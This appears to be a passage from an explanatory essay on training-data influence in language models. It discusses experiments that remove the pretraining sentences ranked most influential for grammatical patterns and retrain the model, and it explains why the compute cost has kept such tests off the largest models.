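The sentences a filter misses can matter a great deal. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns using 67-million-parameter models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences their filter identified as containing it and ranked the rest by relative influence. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters.

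Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The test sentences were not used for the ranking, which guards against selecting documents that fit only the queries. Removing one pattern's sentences lowered accuracy on other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points, so the top sentences were not just ones that affect every pattern.

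Dai and colleagues suggest that a larger drop means more concentrated support. The drop measures how much influence the removed sentences have, but concentration also depends on how much influence the remaining sentences have. A small change can also flip a pattern that the model has barely learned. Drops were larger for patterns on which the original model was less accurate, which could reflect either concentrated support or weak learning.

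For two patterns, they also removed only the top 20,000, which allows a better test.

| Pattern | Extra loss, top 20,000 removed | Extra loss, top 60,000 removed | Share from the first 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("those horses") | 0.130 | 0.217 | 60% |
| Singular or plural verb ("the dress crumples") | 0.041 | 0.102 | 40% |

The shares are calculated from their results. If every sentence had equal influence, the share would be 33%. If influence followed an exponential distribution and half of all sentences had positive scores, it would be about 42%. One pattern therefore looks more concentrated than an exponential distribution, and the other looks about as concentrated. The comparison is rough because relative influence doesn't rank sentences by their expected effect, and the sentences' effects on the loss may not be additive.

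For some patterns, accuracy fell far below chance. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", it dropped from 55% to 6%, where guessing would give 50%, so the retrained model chose the wrong sentence almost every time. One would expect this if the original accuracy was the net result of large opposing influences. Removing text that favors the right answer leaves the opposing text in place, so accuracy can fall by much more than its original margin above chance.

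### Why nobody has tested the largest models

The pretraining tests that remove selected sentences use models with at most a few hundred million parameters and at most 5.6 billion training tokens. Tests on models with 2 or 7 billion parameters cover only fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues report how concentrated pretraining influence is in models with 7 to 52 billion parameters, but neither group retrained those models without the documents ranked most influential.

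Compute is the main obstacle. In the earlier invented example, the top 500 documents had a combined score of about 1.4 nats. If the output varies by 1 nat between runs, detecting that effect would take four or five pretraining runs with the documents and as many without them. At millions of dollars per run, this would cost tens of millions for one query, and another query would need new runs because its top documents are different. MAGIC would remove the training noise, but for each query it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Ruis and colleagues call even a test on part of a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining data "incredibly computationally expensive".

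Retraining would also test only the documents that someone has scored. The top 1% of a five-million-document scan is 50,000 documents, or about 0.0025% of a trillion-token corpus. Removing them and retraining could confirm that they matter as much as their scores suggest, but the unscored text would still contain hundreds of times as many similar documents. Testing a claim about the whole corpus would require scoring every document first. The tail-patch test avoids retraining but measures the effect of adding a passage rather than removing one.

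A test on a small model is feasible. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for their removal experiments, which took most of the study's roughly 5,700 GPU-hours. With similar compute, researchers could score every document for each of a few queries, retrain without the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and compare each resulting change with the sum of the removed documents' unnormalized scores. None of the language-model pretraining studies described here makes that comparison.
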